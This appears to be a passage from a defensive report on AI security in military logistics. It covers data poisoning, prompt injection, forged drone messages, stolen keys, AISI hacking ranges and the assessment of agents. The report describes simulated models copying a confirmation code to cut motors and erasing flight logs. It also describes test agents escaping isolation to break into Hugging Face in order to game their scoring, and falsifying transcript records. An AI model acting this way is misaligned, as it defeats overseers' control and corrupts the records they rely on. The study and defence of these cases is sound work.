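The harness requires someone to confirm any closure that adds more than 30 minutes, using a source that doesn't draw on the road database. A clerk makes a ten-minute call to the engineers who look after the bridge. They say that it is open and that they posted no notice, so the clerk restores the original route and the convoy leaves on time.

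The second source has to be independent, because a copy of the first notice can look like confirmation. Suppose one closure notice in 20 is false, and an independent source wrongly confirms one false notice in 20. Both will then be wrong for about one notice in 400. If the second source is instead a road map that copies half its closures from the same database as the first, both will be wrong for about one in 38.

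The rule must also cover reports that a bridge is open or can carry a certain weight. If such a report is false, the convoy may lose a truck, which is worse than the two-hour delay caused by a false report of a closure. If the sources disagree and nobody can reach the engineers, the convoy should take the detour.

An attacker could also overload the clerk who checks road closures by posting many false ones. At ten minutes each, forty false closures in one night would take nearly seven hours to check. The clerk should start with the roads that the next convoys need, and the database should limit who can post closures.

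### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also try to corrupt a model before anyone uses it, by planting documents on the public web and hoping a developer will train on them. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker needed to supply a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Large models would then be hard to poison because they train on so much text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). Attacks with 250 poisoned documents worked on every size of model, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred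 documents were too few. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. A share of 0.1 per cent would have required about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

The planted behaviour was simple. The model produced gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared and wrote normally otherwise. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues made one model switch from English to German and others answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data.

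These results don't show that somebody could subvert a military planning system. A supply officer would immediately notice a fuel plan full of gibberish. A saboteur would want plausible plans with slightly wrong quantities, and Souly and colleagues say it is unknown whether planting more complex behaviour takes more documents. The documents would have to get past the developer's filters, and the trigger would have to appear in the army's requests. The planted behaviour would also have to survive the developer's safety training before release, which the study didn't test. Further training on clean text did weaken the switch to German. The models were also much smaller than today's leading ones, so it is an extrapolation to say that the number of documents needed would stay constant for those.

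Tampering with an army's own fine-tuning data is a more realistic worry. Suppose the army fine-tunes a model on 100,000 maintenance reports, and a contractor has slipped in 250 bad ones. An inspector who reads 500 reports at random has a 71 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad report, but may not recognise it. However, the army knows who wrote each report, whereas the developer of a general model doesn't know who wrote most of the web pages it trains on. The army can leave out reports from unknown sources, and can compare the new model with the old one on the same requests before putting the new one into use.

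### Forged drone messages

Commands and status reports travel between a drone and the ground as radio or network messages. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Adaptive and Secure UAV Control*, Dharmalingam (2026) warns that drones rely on communication standards that neither encrypt nor authenticate these messages. Without authentication, the receiver can't tell who sent a message. A false battery reading could make an agent call a drone home with the water still on board, and a false delivery report could make it cancel the second flight.

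One of Ramos Silva and Burke's drone simulators accepted commands from anyone on the internet until they moved it to a private encrypted network.

The standard remedy is a secret key shared by the drone and the ground station. The sender uses the key to compute a short code from each message, and the receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. A timestamp lets the receiver also reject a genuine message that an outsider has recorded and sent again later. MAVLink 2, the current version of the common drone standard, makes this signing optional, so a force has to check that it is switched on.

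A valid code proves that the sender had the key but not that the message is true. A drone that has received a false satellite signal will sign its false position like any other message. Each drone should also have its own key, so that an enemy who recovers one drone can't imitate the rest.

Software can also look for messages that don't match how a drone is flying. Dharmalingam's detector, which uses language models, was right 92.6 per cent of the time and found about 92 per cent of the anomalies. It added a delay of about 850 milliseconds, during which a drone flying at 10 metres a second would travel 8.5 metres. False alarms may be a bigger problem than the delay. If such a detector wrongly flagged 7 per cent of normal messages, and a drone sent ten messages a second, the operator would get 42 false alarms a minute. The detector can support authentication but is a poor substitute for it.

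### Limiting the damage

The NCSC advises designers to assume that a model can be confused, and to consider what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. For example, if an agent that reads suppliers' emails can also place orders and change delivery addresses, a stranger might be able to make it do either by sending it an email. The worst result would be a bad draft if the agent could only save drafts.

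Separate programs can read the emails and place the orders. A model with no tools reads the emails and fills in fixed fields for the item, quantity and date. The program that places orders receives only those fields. An instruction hidden in an email then can't reach the ordering program, though a false quantity still can.

Ramos Silva and Burke cite a test on small controllers in which the format checks of MCP, the protocol that connects models to tools, stopped 1 per cent of prompt-injection attempts. A stricter protocol stopped 78 per cent.

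In Ramos Silva and Burke's own simulated flights, the fixed limits on height, speed and area held every time, but the confirmation step for dangerous commands sometimes failed. The server replied to such a command with a one-time code, and the model had to repeat the command with the code. This stopped forged codes and accidental commands, but some models that persisted with the forged order copied the code and cut the motors. The code should go to a person by a separate route, which Ramos Silva and Burke leave for future work. The emergency stop that GPT-5.2 used hadn't required a code, an oversight they have since corrected.

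Even with all these defences, a language model may be unsuitable for systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk, according to the NCSC as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. A unit could reasonably let an agent read emails from strangers or release ammunition, but it shouldn't let the same agent do both.

### What the records would show

Each kind of corruption leaves different traces, and a force can find them only if it has kept the right records.

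| Corruption | Likely trace | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | The agent does something its order didn't call for, soon after reading the text | Every document and camera image the model received |
| False notice | The agent's steps look normal, but the notice conflicts with another source | Who added each database entry, and when |
| Poisoned training data | The model misbehaves whenever a certain phrase appears, and other models don't | The model version and the full inputs, so that staff can run them again |
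| Forged drone message | The drone received a command that the ground station never sent, or the reverse | Separate logs on the drone and on the ground |

Planted instructions may be the easiest to trace. In Samarakoon and colleagues' trials, the notes succeeded 1,105 times, and the model's explanation mentioned the note in 99.9 per cent of those cases. Software could search the explanations for these mentions and alert an operator before the robot moves. However, the trials required an explanation with every answer, and a working system may not. Searching explanations also wouldn't expose the forged bridge notice, because an agent should mention a reported bridge closure whether or not it is real.

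Flight logs have to be kept where the model cannot erase them. In a few of Ramos Silva and Burke's trials, a model that followed the forged order also erased the simulated drone's flight logs. A record of the erasure remained in the server's own log, because the software only adds entries to it. But that log is unsigned, and someone who took control of the server could rewrite it.

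## Attacks on the computers, networks and buildings that run a model

An intruder who controls the computers that run a model doesn't need to fool the model with a forged bridge notice. In scenario C, where a division was planning a river crossing, an intruder with an administrator's account could shut the model down or steal from it. An enemy can also stop the service without breaking into a computer, by jamming the link to it or bombing the building that houses the computers.

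### What an attacker can reach

Attackers can target the accounts people use to log in to a host system and the access keys programs use, which are strings of characters that prove a program may use the model. They can also target the serving software, which loads the model weights, passes each request to the model and returns the answer. The table lists these targets and the physical ones.

| Target | What the attacker gains | Harm | Likely first sign |
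|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and access keys | Use of the model at the owner's expense; an administrator's account may open everything else on the host | Theft, and with an administrator's account also altered output or lost service | Requests at odd hours, or an unexpected bill |
| Serving software | Every request and answer, and the ability to change them | Theft or altered output | Answers differ from those of a clean copy |
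| Model weights | A private copy of the model, or a changed model in place of the real one | Theft or altered output | A very large outgoing transfer, or a file that no longer matches its fingerprint |
| Link to the field | Silence at a chosen moment; also the messages, if nobody encrypted them | Lost service, sometimes theft | Units lose contact |
| Power and cooling | A shutdown | Lost service | Alarms within minutes |
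| Buildings | Destruction, or physical access to the machines | Lost service or theft | Damage is obvious, but a copied disk isn't |

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the whole file of weights. Changing a single weight changes the code, so staff can easily detect a swapped model if they keep the original fingerprint on another system.

Altered serving software is harder to detect because the weights stay the same. The staff could send a random sample of the day's requests to a second copy of the model on a separate host and compare the answers. If an intruder changes 2 per cent of the answers and the staff recheck 50 a day, they have a 64 per cent chance each day of including at least one changed answer. Models word their answers differently each time, so the staff should compare something fixed, such as the list of constraints the model writes for the optimiser. A random sample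 will probably miss an intruder who changes only one answer, on the night of the river crossing, so the staff should recheck every plan that could cost lives.

Most intruders get in by familiar routes. At large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began with phishing, misuse of a valid account, a weakness in internet-facing software or a weakness in a remote-access service, according to ITPro's article on the NCSC's annual report, *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. An army that hosts a model therefore needs the same basic defences as any large company.

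### Stolen access keys

Criminals already steal access to language models. In its September report, Anthropic links a group of cases, GTG-50014, to affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. The intruders took AI access keys from several organisations they had broken into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

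According to Anthropic, a criminal can sell a stolen key or use it to get free computing and conceal who is responsible, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner. Another attacker, a French-speaking political activist, worked for a month using only stolen keys, mixing requests with those of the keys' owners. Anthropic says the keys came from its customers' systems and that nobody in these cases broke into Anthropic's own systems.

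If a thief gets the key that a haulage contractor's planning software uses, the thief's requests may use up the contractor's allowance, or the developer may notice the attacks and block the key. Either way, the contractor can't plan deliveries until somebody issues a new key. The thief may also be able to read the contractor's earlier requests if the service stores them and the key gives access to them.

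Keys that expire daily and work only from the contractor's own network would have made three weeks of misuse much harder. But they don't help if the intruder is still inside the contractor's computers, where the new keys arrive. Anthropic describes another group whose malware stayed on victims' machines and sent each new login to the thieves.

These break-ins can be too fast for a staff that reads its security alerts once a day. In one GTG-50014 case, the intruders went from one stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they broke into a software provider and from there took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Hauliers who share a booking service could all have their records stolen in the same way, however well each protects its own computers.

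Recovery can fail too. The activist planted malicious code in one victim's backups, so restoring them would have let the intruder back in. A force should keep some backups where nobody on the live system can change them.

### Copying the weights

A model's owner can cancel a stolen access key but not a stolen copy of the model's weights. A thief can retrain the copy to answer requests it would have refused, or privately test thousands of misleading documents on it and then plant the most effective one where the army's model will read it.

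An attacker gains nothing by stealing the weights of an unmodified open-weight model. But if an army has fine-tuned the model on its own maintenance reports, the attacker may be able to recover some of what was in the reports from the changed weights.

The size of the file gives defenders some help. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At 100 megabits per second, copying it out takes

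8 × 10¹² bits / 10⁸ bits per second = 80,000 seconds

or about 22 hours. If the host limits outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the same theft takes about three months. Answers are short pieces of text, so a host that serves a few hundred officers can live with a fairly low limit. A terabyte isn't an absurd amount to steal, though. The GTG-50014 intruders took more than that from one technology company.

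Anthropic's report describes a Russian-speaking criminal group, GTG-50020, that attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days. The group had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial companies. Its stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. It tried more than a dozen approaches, and all of them failed. Success would have let the group use the model but would not have given it the weights, which would have been a much larger gain.

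### How far models can break into networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts.

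Ten attempts is a small sample. If both versions had a 45 per cent chance of success on each attempt, the newer one would still beat the older by at least three successes about 13 per cent of the time. But the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before, so the improvement was probably real. The newer version kept the same product name, so a force that tests a model once and then accepts updates may not know what it is running.

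A small gain at each step makes a large difference over 32 steps. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, raising the reliability of each from 96.3 to 98.4 per cent would double the chance of finishing from 30 to 60 per cent.

AISI also tracks the length of single hacking tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, an almost sixfold increase each year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The newest models complete nearly all of the longest tasks in the set, so AISI can no longer use it to measure them well.

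AISI had meanwhile spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy, with help from a security company and advice from the NCSC. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The range is far better protected than The Last Ones and contains no deliberate weaknesses. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

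GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). The headline's five hours is misleading, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, at a cost of $168, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Most criminals could afford either amount, and both are tiny for an intelligence service.

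Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent, but that would be enough for an attacker who can try again. AISI had expected the range to last much longer. It also saw the models do something new. They experimented to work out how the protected systems behaved, and built their own tools when the existing ones didn't work.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer wouldn't get this performance. But anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, put open-weight models four to eight months behind closed ones. If that gap still holds, an open-weight model about as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, would appear between January and May 2027.

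### What the simulated networks leave out

Nobody was defending The Last Ones. It had no security staff, and a model lost nothing by setting off an alert. This omission matters a great deal in a long attack. Suppose a model completes the 32 steps 60 per cent of the time when nobody is watching, and that defenders have a 5 per cent chance of catching it and throwing it out at each step. Its chance of finishing is then

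0.6 × 0.95³² ≈ 0.12

or about 12 per cent. Even rather poor defenders would stop most of the attempts, provided that they can act on what they see. Real attackers would respond by making less noise, which would slow them down.

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but again no security team. Help Net Security lists other gaps. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it didn't work properly in the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest security updates. The simulation had no real users, cloud services or old equipment, and the goal was narrow. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

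AISI calls the result a floor on what the models can do, because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human partner could improve it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. These views are compatible, because AISI is describing what the models could do with more help, while Haigh is describing networks that somebody is monitoring. Haigh also thinks that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks, so a small haulier with no security team could be easier to break into.

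None of these tests used a military network, and the models started with a connection to the network they were attacking. Getting that connection is the hard part if an army's classified network has no link to the internet, because an intruder first needs an insider, a contractor's laptop or a piece of tampered equipment. The tests are better evidence of what could happen once an intruder is inside, and they suggest that even a network that is hard to enter needs strong internal protection.

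AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so its results are of little use for estimating how much they would help an intelligence service that already has good hackers. Such a service may benefit mainly by reaching more targets, since it could attack a hundred hauliers at once instead of choosing five.

AI-assisted attacks are happening outside the laboratory. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent ones on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British department. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* identifies the British target as the Department for Work and Pensions, and says that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase may come from victims who are now looking for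 signs of AI. The reports don't show which attacks would have failed without it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of agents breaking into a model host happened by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores models and datasets for others to download and run. A prototype that OpenAI never planned to release was responsible for most of this activity.

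OpenAI invited outside investigators from Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents were trying to pass their test, but some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents had soon found a way to produce the answers without doing the tasks, but they concluded from a paper about the test that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained each answer.

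According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the scoring software worked. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more. Either way, the attack was pointless because OpenAI's version of the software never made the check the agents were trying to get past.

OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained a limited amount of internal data, along with passwords and keys for Hugging Face's live systems. Some agents copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Afterwards, agents gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its services.

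OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What somebody noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident didn't know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to a running test | The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it |
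| 5 July | Heavy activity by agents had knocked out an internal service | Staff repaired the service, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by an unknown AI agent | Hugging Face had contained it and told the police |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials at OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the test, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

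Monitoring software sent alerts more than once, but the people who received them treated each as a separate technical fault. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* criticises OpenAI for patching the immediate weaknesses and carrying on. An army could make the same mistake if one office repairs its servers and another supervises its agents, since neither would see the whole pattern.

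Hugging Face knew about the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI's disclosure came five days after Hugging Face's. In wartime, an ally whose logistics network was attacked might wrongly blame the enemy during a similar delay.

In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record by making one command look like another. The falsifications were small, but they are another problem for investigators and a good reason to keep a host's logs, like a drone's, where agents can't alter them.

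The investigation had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 very long transcripts, mostly using AI agents that they call unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's earlier disclosure independently confirms that the break-in happened, but the account of why the agents broke in depends on records that OpenAI supplied.

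The case shows that agents can break into a real, working host even when it has defenders, although the defenders did catch them. It doesn't show how often this would happen with the safeguards that OpenAI uses for its public products. The agents also had enormous computing resources. For a military host, the case means that an intruder may start out as one of the force's own agents, so the host also needs protection against attacks from inside.

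### Power, cables and buildings

A data centre is difficult to hide because it needs a large power supply and cooling equipment, and its address is often public. An enemy with missiles may find it easier to hit the building, or the substation that feeds it, than to break into its network.

The usual protection against losing a data centre is to have a second one, but this helps much less if the same fault can disable both. Suppose each of two sites is out of action 1 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down at once for about 53 minutes a year. If half of each site's failures come from a shared substation, both are down for about 44 hours a year, and in wartime an enemy can choose when by attacking the substation.

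Commercial hosts may have to report more of these failures. According to ITPro, a planned British law would bring data centres and companies that run other firms' computers under its security rules, and would require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Such reports would help a defence ministry that rents space from these companies, but a military staff in the middle of a river crossing would need to know within minutes.

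Smaller hosts have the same weaknesses. A division could put its own server in a shelter near the headquarters. If the server draws 10 kilowatts and its diesel generator burns 0.3 litres per kilowatt-hour, the generator needs 72 litres of fuel a day. A model that runs on this server and plans fuel deliveries would need those deliveries to keep running. The generator's heat and noise may also help an enemy find it.

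### Where should a force run its model?

A force can rent a model in a commercial cloud, run one on a classified network or put a small one on a vehicle.

| | Commercial cloud | Classified network | Small model on a vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Anyone on the internet can try to log in; the provider's staff and other customers add risk | An intruder first needs a way in; an insider already has one | Few people can reach it, but an enemy may capture it |
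| Capability | The newest and largest models | Large models, often after a wait for security approval | Limited by the vehicle's computer, power and cooling |
| When the link fails | The unit loses the model | Headquarters may keep it, but units beyond the break lose it | The model keeps working with old data |

The commercial cloud is not necessarily the least secure place to run a model, because a big provider can afford specialists who watch its network all night and can install a security update on thousands of machines within hours. Haigh wants organisations to deal with weaknesses within hours instead of days. That is hard on a classified network, where somebody may have to approve each update and carry it across by hand, and nearly impossible on a vehicle that has been out of contact for a week.

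The small model's main weakness is its limited ability, as Chang and colleagues found with helpful signs. It can still search a repair manual or turn a unit's message into a list of items and quantities. A vehicle can also carry an optimiser for a few depots, because it needs very little computing power.

Old data can spoil a plan even if the model works perfectly. Suppose a vehicle stores the stock figures of 20 depots, and each figure has a 5 per cent chance of changing enough to matter on any day. After one day without contact, the chance that all 20 are still right is

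0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

and after three days it is about 5 per cent. The harness should therefore show the age of every figure, and the officer should send a motorcyclist or make a radio call before relying on one.

Capture is less serious if the vehicle carries an ordinary open-weight model, because the enemy learns nothing from the weights. The stored requests and stock figures are more valuable to the enemy, so the unit should encrypt them and keep only what the vehicle needs.

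For most logistics work, it makes sense to run a large model at headquarters and a small one on each vehicle. The large model can plan next week's deliveries at headquarters, where it has current data and people have time to check the results. Each vehicle keeps the latest approved plan, an optimiser and the small model, which answers questions. A division could test this setup by switching off the large model for a day every few months and recording which deliveries arrive late. Staff would also get practice working without the large model, so an outage during an operation would do much less harm.

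### Models on the defender's side

Defenders can use the same abilities to find weaknesses before an enemy does. AISI had several leading models examine its cloud systems, and every one found faults worth fixing. CSIS reports that AI systems found 18 previously unknown weaknesses in real software and produced 11 repairs in a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. That left at least seven for people to fix, so a host that buys such a tool will also need more engineers to deal with what it finds.

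Models also help after an attack. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events from the July break-in in hours instead of days. Similar speed could let a division find out before a river crossing whether an intruder had accessed or changed its bridge records. Wijk and colleagues' trouble with unreliable agents suggests that staff should still check the important findings themselves.

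Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes the work closest to military logistics. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to imitate known attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Defenders imitate attacks to see which ones their equipment would miss. The laboratory estimates that reconstructing an attack with Claude took three hours instead of several weeks. When one of the tools the researchers had supplied failed, Claude switched to another known technique.

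The laboratory estimated the figure of several weeks itself and did not time human experts. Claude also had software that the researchers had written for the task, and the three hours may not include the time they spent writing it. But the work dates from the summer of 2025 and used Claude Sonnet 4, which is far weaker than the models that solved Zero Energy, so a current model would probably need less help.

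Speed is especially useful here because defenders can repeat the attack after each change to see whether the change worked. A base may run a three-week test once a year, but it can run a three-hour test after every software update. The pumps and generators that cool and power a server room would be good candidates for this kind of testing. Engineers would first need a simulation of them, because testing the live equipment could cause an outage.

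## Deciding whether a system is safe enough to rely on

Before a brigade lets an agent plan its fuel, an assessor has to decide whether the agent is good enough. The assessor won't know every way the agent can fail. But waiting for a perfect agent makes no sense, because the staff's existing methods also leave units short of fuel, so the assessor has to compare the agent with those methods.

### Setting the pass mark first

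A model should be tested on a specific task, such as turning the battalions' messages into a weekly fuel plan that an officer can check in ten minutes, because "helps with logistics" is too vague to test. The worst error in the fuel task is a plan that leaves a battalion out of fuel and within reach of the enemy. The worse the possible error, the more testing the model needs, so most of the testing described below is unnecessary for a model that only fills in travel forms.

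The assessor should set the pass mark before seeing any results. Suppose the mark is 300 plans in a row without a serious error. An agent that makes a serious error in 1 per cent of its plans will pass about 5 per cent of the time by luck. If the supplier may adjust the agent and try again after each failure, the agent has about an even chance of passing within 14 attempts, even if the adjustments don't help.

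Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave the US government similar advice. Its *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) recommends that agencies define in advance the results they expect and write acceptable failure rates into contracts for prototypes.

The mark should apply to average performance, since the average run on Drone-Bench was about six months behind the best one. It should also count a refusal as a failure, because the guns go without artillery shells whether a model refuses to plan the delivery or sends the shells to the wrong place.

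### How much 300 successes prove

Suppose a fuel plan takes ten steps, from reading the messages to drafting the orders. If each step goes right 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole plan goes right is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

or about 90 per cent. For the whole plan to reach 99 per cent, each step has to be about 99.9 per cent reliable. If the errors aren't independent, the result can only be slightly worse, at 90.0 per cent, and it may be better. In the best case, all ten steps fail on the same confusing requests, and 99 per cent of plans go right.

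Suppose the agent has produced 300 good plans in a row. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of such a run would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So the assessor can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. At that rate, an agent that makes one plan a day would still produce three or four bad plans a year.

As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure show that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If one trial fails, considerably more trials are needed to show the same limit.

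| To show, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

A brigade that makes one plan a day would need eight years to collect 3,000 trials, while a hundred such brigades pooling their results would need a month. This only works if somebody checks the plans and reports the failures.

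The trials also have to be independent. Thirty requests run ten times each make 300 trials, but if the agent always handles a repeated request the same way, they count as only 30, and the failure rate could be almost 10 per cent.

Random selection can miss the cases that matter most. If one request in 200 mixes gallons with litres, a random sample of 300 requests has a 22 per cent chance of including none. The assessor should add such requests deliberately and give them their own pass mark. The unit's old messages, with their typing errors and missing dates, are a good source of realistic cases. After these tests, the agent can plan alongside the staff for a month while the trucks follow only the staff's plans.

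### Why the figures don't cover an enemy

These calculations apply to accidental errors, but an enemy looks for requests that the agent gets wrong and sends those. Suppose one message in a million has a wording that makes the agent change a delivery address. Three hundred random trials would have a 0.03 per cent chance of including such a message. The agent would rarely fail in ordinary use, but an enemy who found the wording might make it fail every time, along with the agents of every other brigade that uses the same model. If the model is open-weight, the enemy can search for the wording on a private copy for as long as it likes.

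The ten-step figure has the same weakness. An attacker needs to corrupt only one step and will choose the easiest.

The assessor also needs a red team, skilled people who attack the system with the tools and knowledge an enemy would have. They might report that five people found two ways into the system in ten days. The assessor can't turn this into a failure rate, since five other people might have found a third way, but it gives some idea of how hard an enemy would have to work.

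Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee wants to require such testing. Its draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would have the Pentagon's operational test office ensure that autonomous weapons and military AI work against "adaptive adversaries". The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

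### The officer is part of the system

A battalion receives whatever fuel the agent and the officer decide on together, so the assessor should test them together. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 plans, of which 20 are bad. The officer corrects 12 of the bad ones but spoils five good ones by changing them, which leaves 13 bad plans. If the same officer would have made 15 bad plans with the old software, the agent has saved a lot of time but hardly improved the plans.

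The test should include planted errors at about the rate the agent makes them, because an officer who expects twenty errors in a morning will probably catch a larger share of them than one who sees an error once a month.

The form of approval also matters. While the officer is asleep, an agent that needs approval for every plan can't carry out any of them, whereas an agent that acts unless the officer objects will carry out all of them.

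US targeting doctrine now leaves room for AI that acts without waiting for approval. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The revised doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns against over-reliance on AI and calls for clear ethical guidelines without providing them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may well be true today, since the new wording comes from a chapter on the future of targeting.

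Monitoring works better for supplies than for weapons, because an officer who notices a mistake can usually call back a truck. An agent that reorders bootlaces when stocks run low hardly needs approval.

In *Regulating LLMs in Warfare*, Solomon suggests keeping a log for sensitive plans that contains the request, the model's output and a short justification from the official who approved the plan. The justification is useful because the official has to read the plan to explain why it is right, unless a model writes the explanation too.

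### Limits, a fallback and a way out

An agent with fewer permissions can do less damage. The fuel agent might draft all the orders but need approval to send any of five tonnes or more. Apollo Research recommends starting with low stakes, few permissions and unclassified information, and going back to controlled tests if the model does something worrying. The fuel agent could start with one battalion in barracks, move on to a brigade exercise and plan for a real operation only after that.

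The staff should have to pass a test of their own, such as planning a week's fuel within twelve hours without the model. They will get slower at this if they never practise. The Senate committee shares this concern, and its draft bill would have the Pentagon assess how AI use affects essential military skills.

The assessor and commander should also agree in advance on when to withdraw the agent. Suppose the staff recheck 100 plans a month and suspend the agent if two or more contain serious errors. An agent that makes a serious error in one plan in 1,000 would be suspended in about one month in 200. An agent that has deteriorated to one in 20 would have a 96 per cent chance of being suspended in the first month. A new version of the model also needs a new assessment, even if it has the same name.

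Monitoring is easy to neglect. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Even if the GAO had picked the ten at random, the share across all the projects could be from 7 to 65 per cent.

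### When a model pursues the wrong goal

A model is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its user intends. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington research institute CNAS, argues that armed forces should treat misalignment as a separate problem from ordinary unreliability.

Unreliable systems can kill people even when they aren't misaligned. In 1991, a timing error in the software of a Patriot missile battery caused it to miss an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran. In 2003, Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three allied service members. CNAS points out that engineers can trace the explicit rules in conventional software, and that decades of investment in testing have worked reasonably well for it. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, so engineers can't read its code to find out what it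 will do. The comparison is fair, but the Patriot failures show that faults can also be deadly in software that engineers can read.

Improving an unreliable system usually makes it safer, but improving a misaligned one may make it better at doing the wrong thing. A misaligned system may also pass every test. CNAS describes an agent that learned to run through obstacle courses to a coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the right-hand end. A supply agent could similarly learn to serve whichever unit reports first, if the unit in greatest need always happened to report first in its training exercises. Nobody would notice the mistake until a unit under fire reported last.

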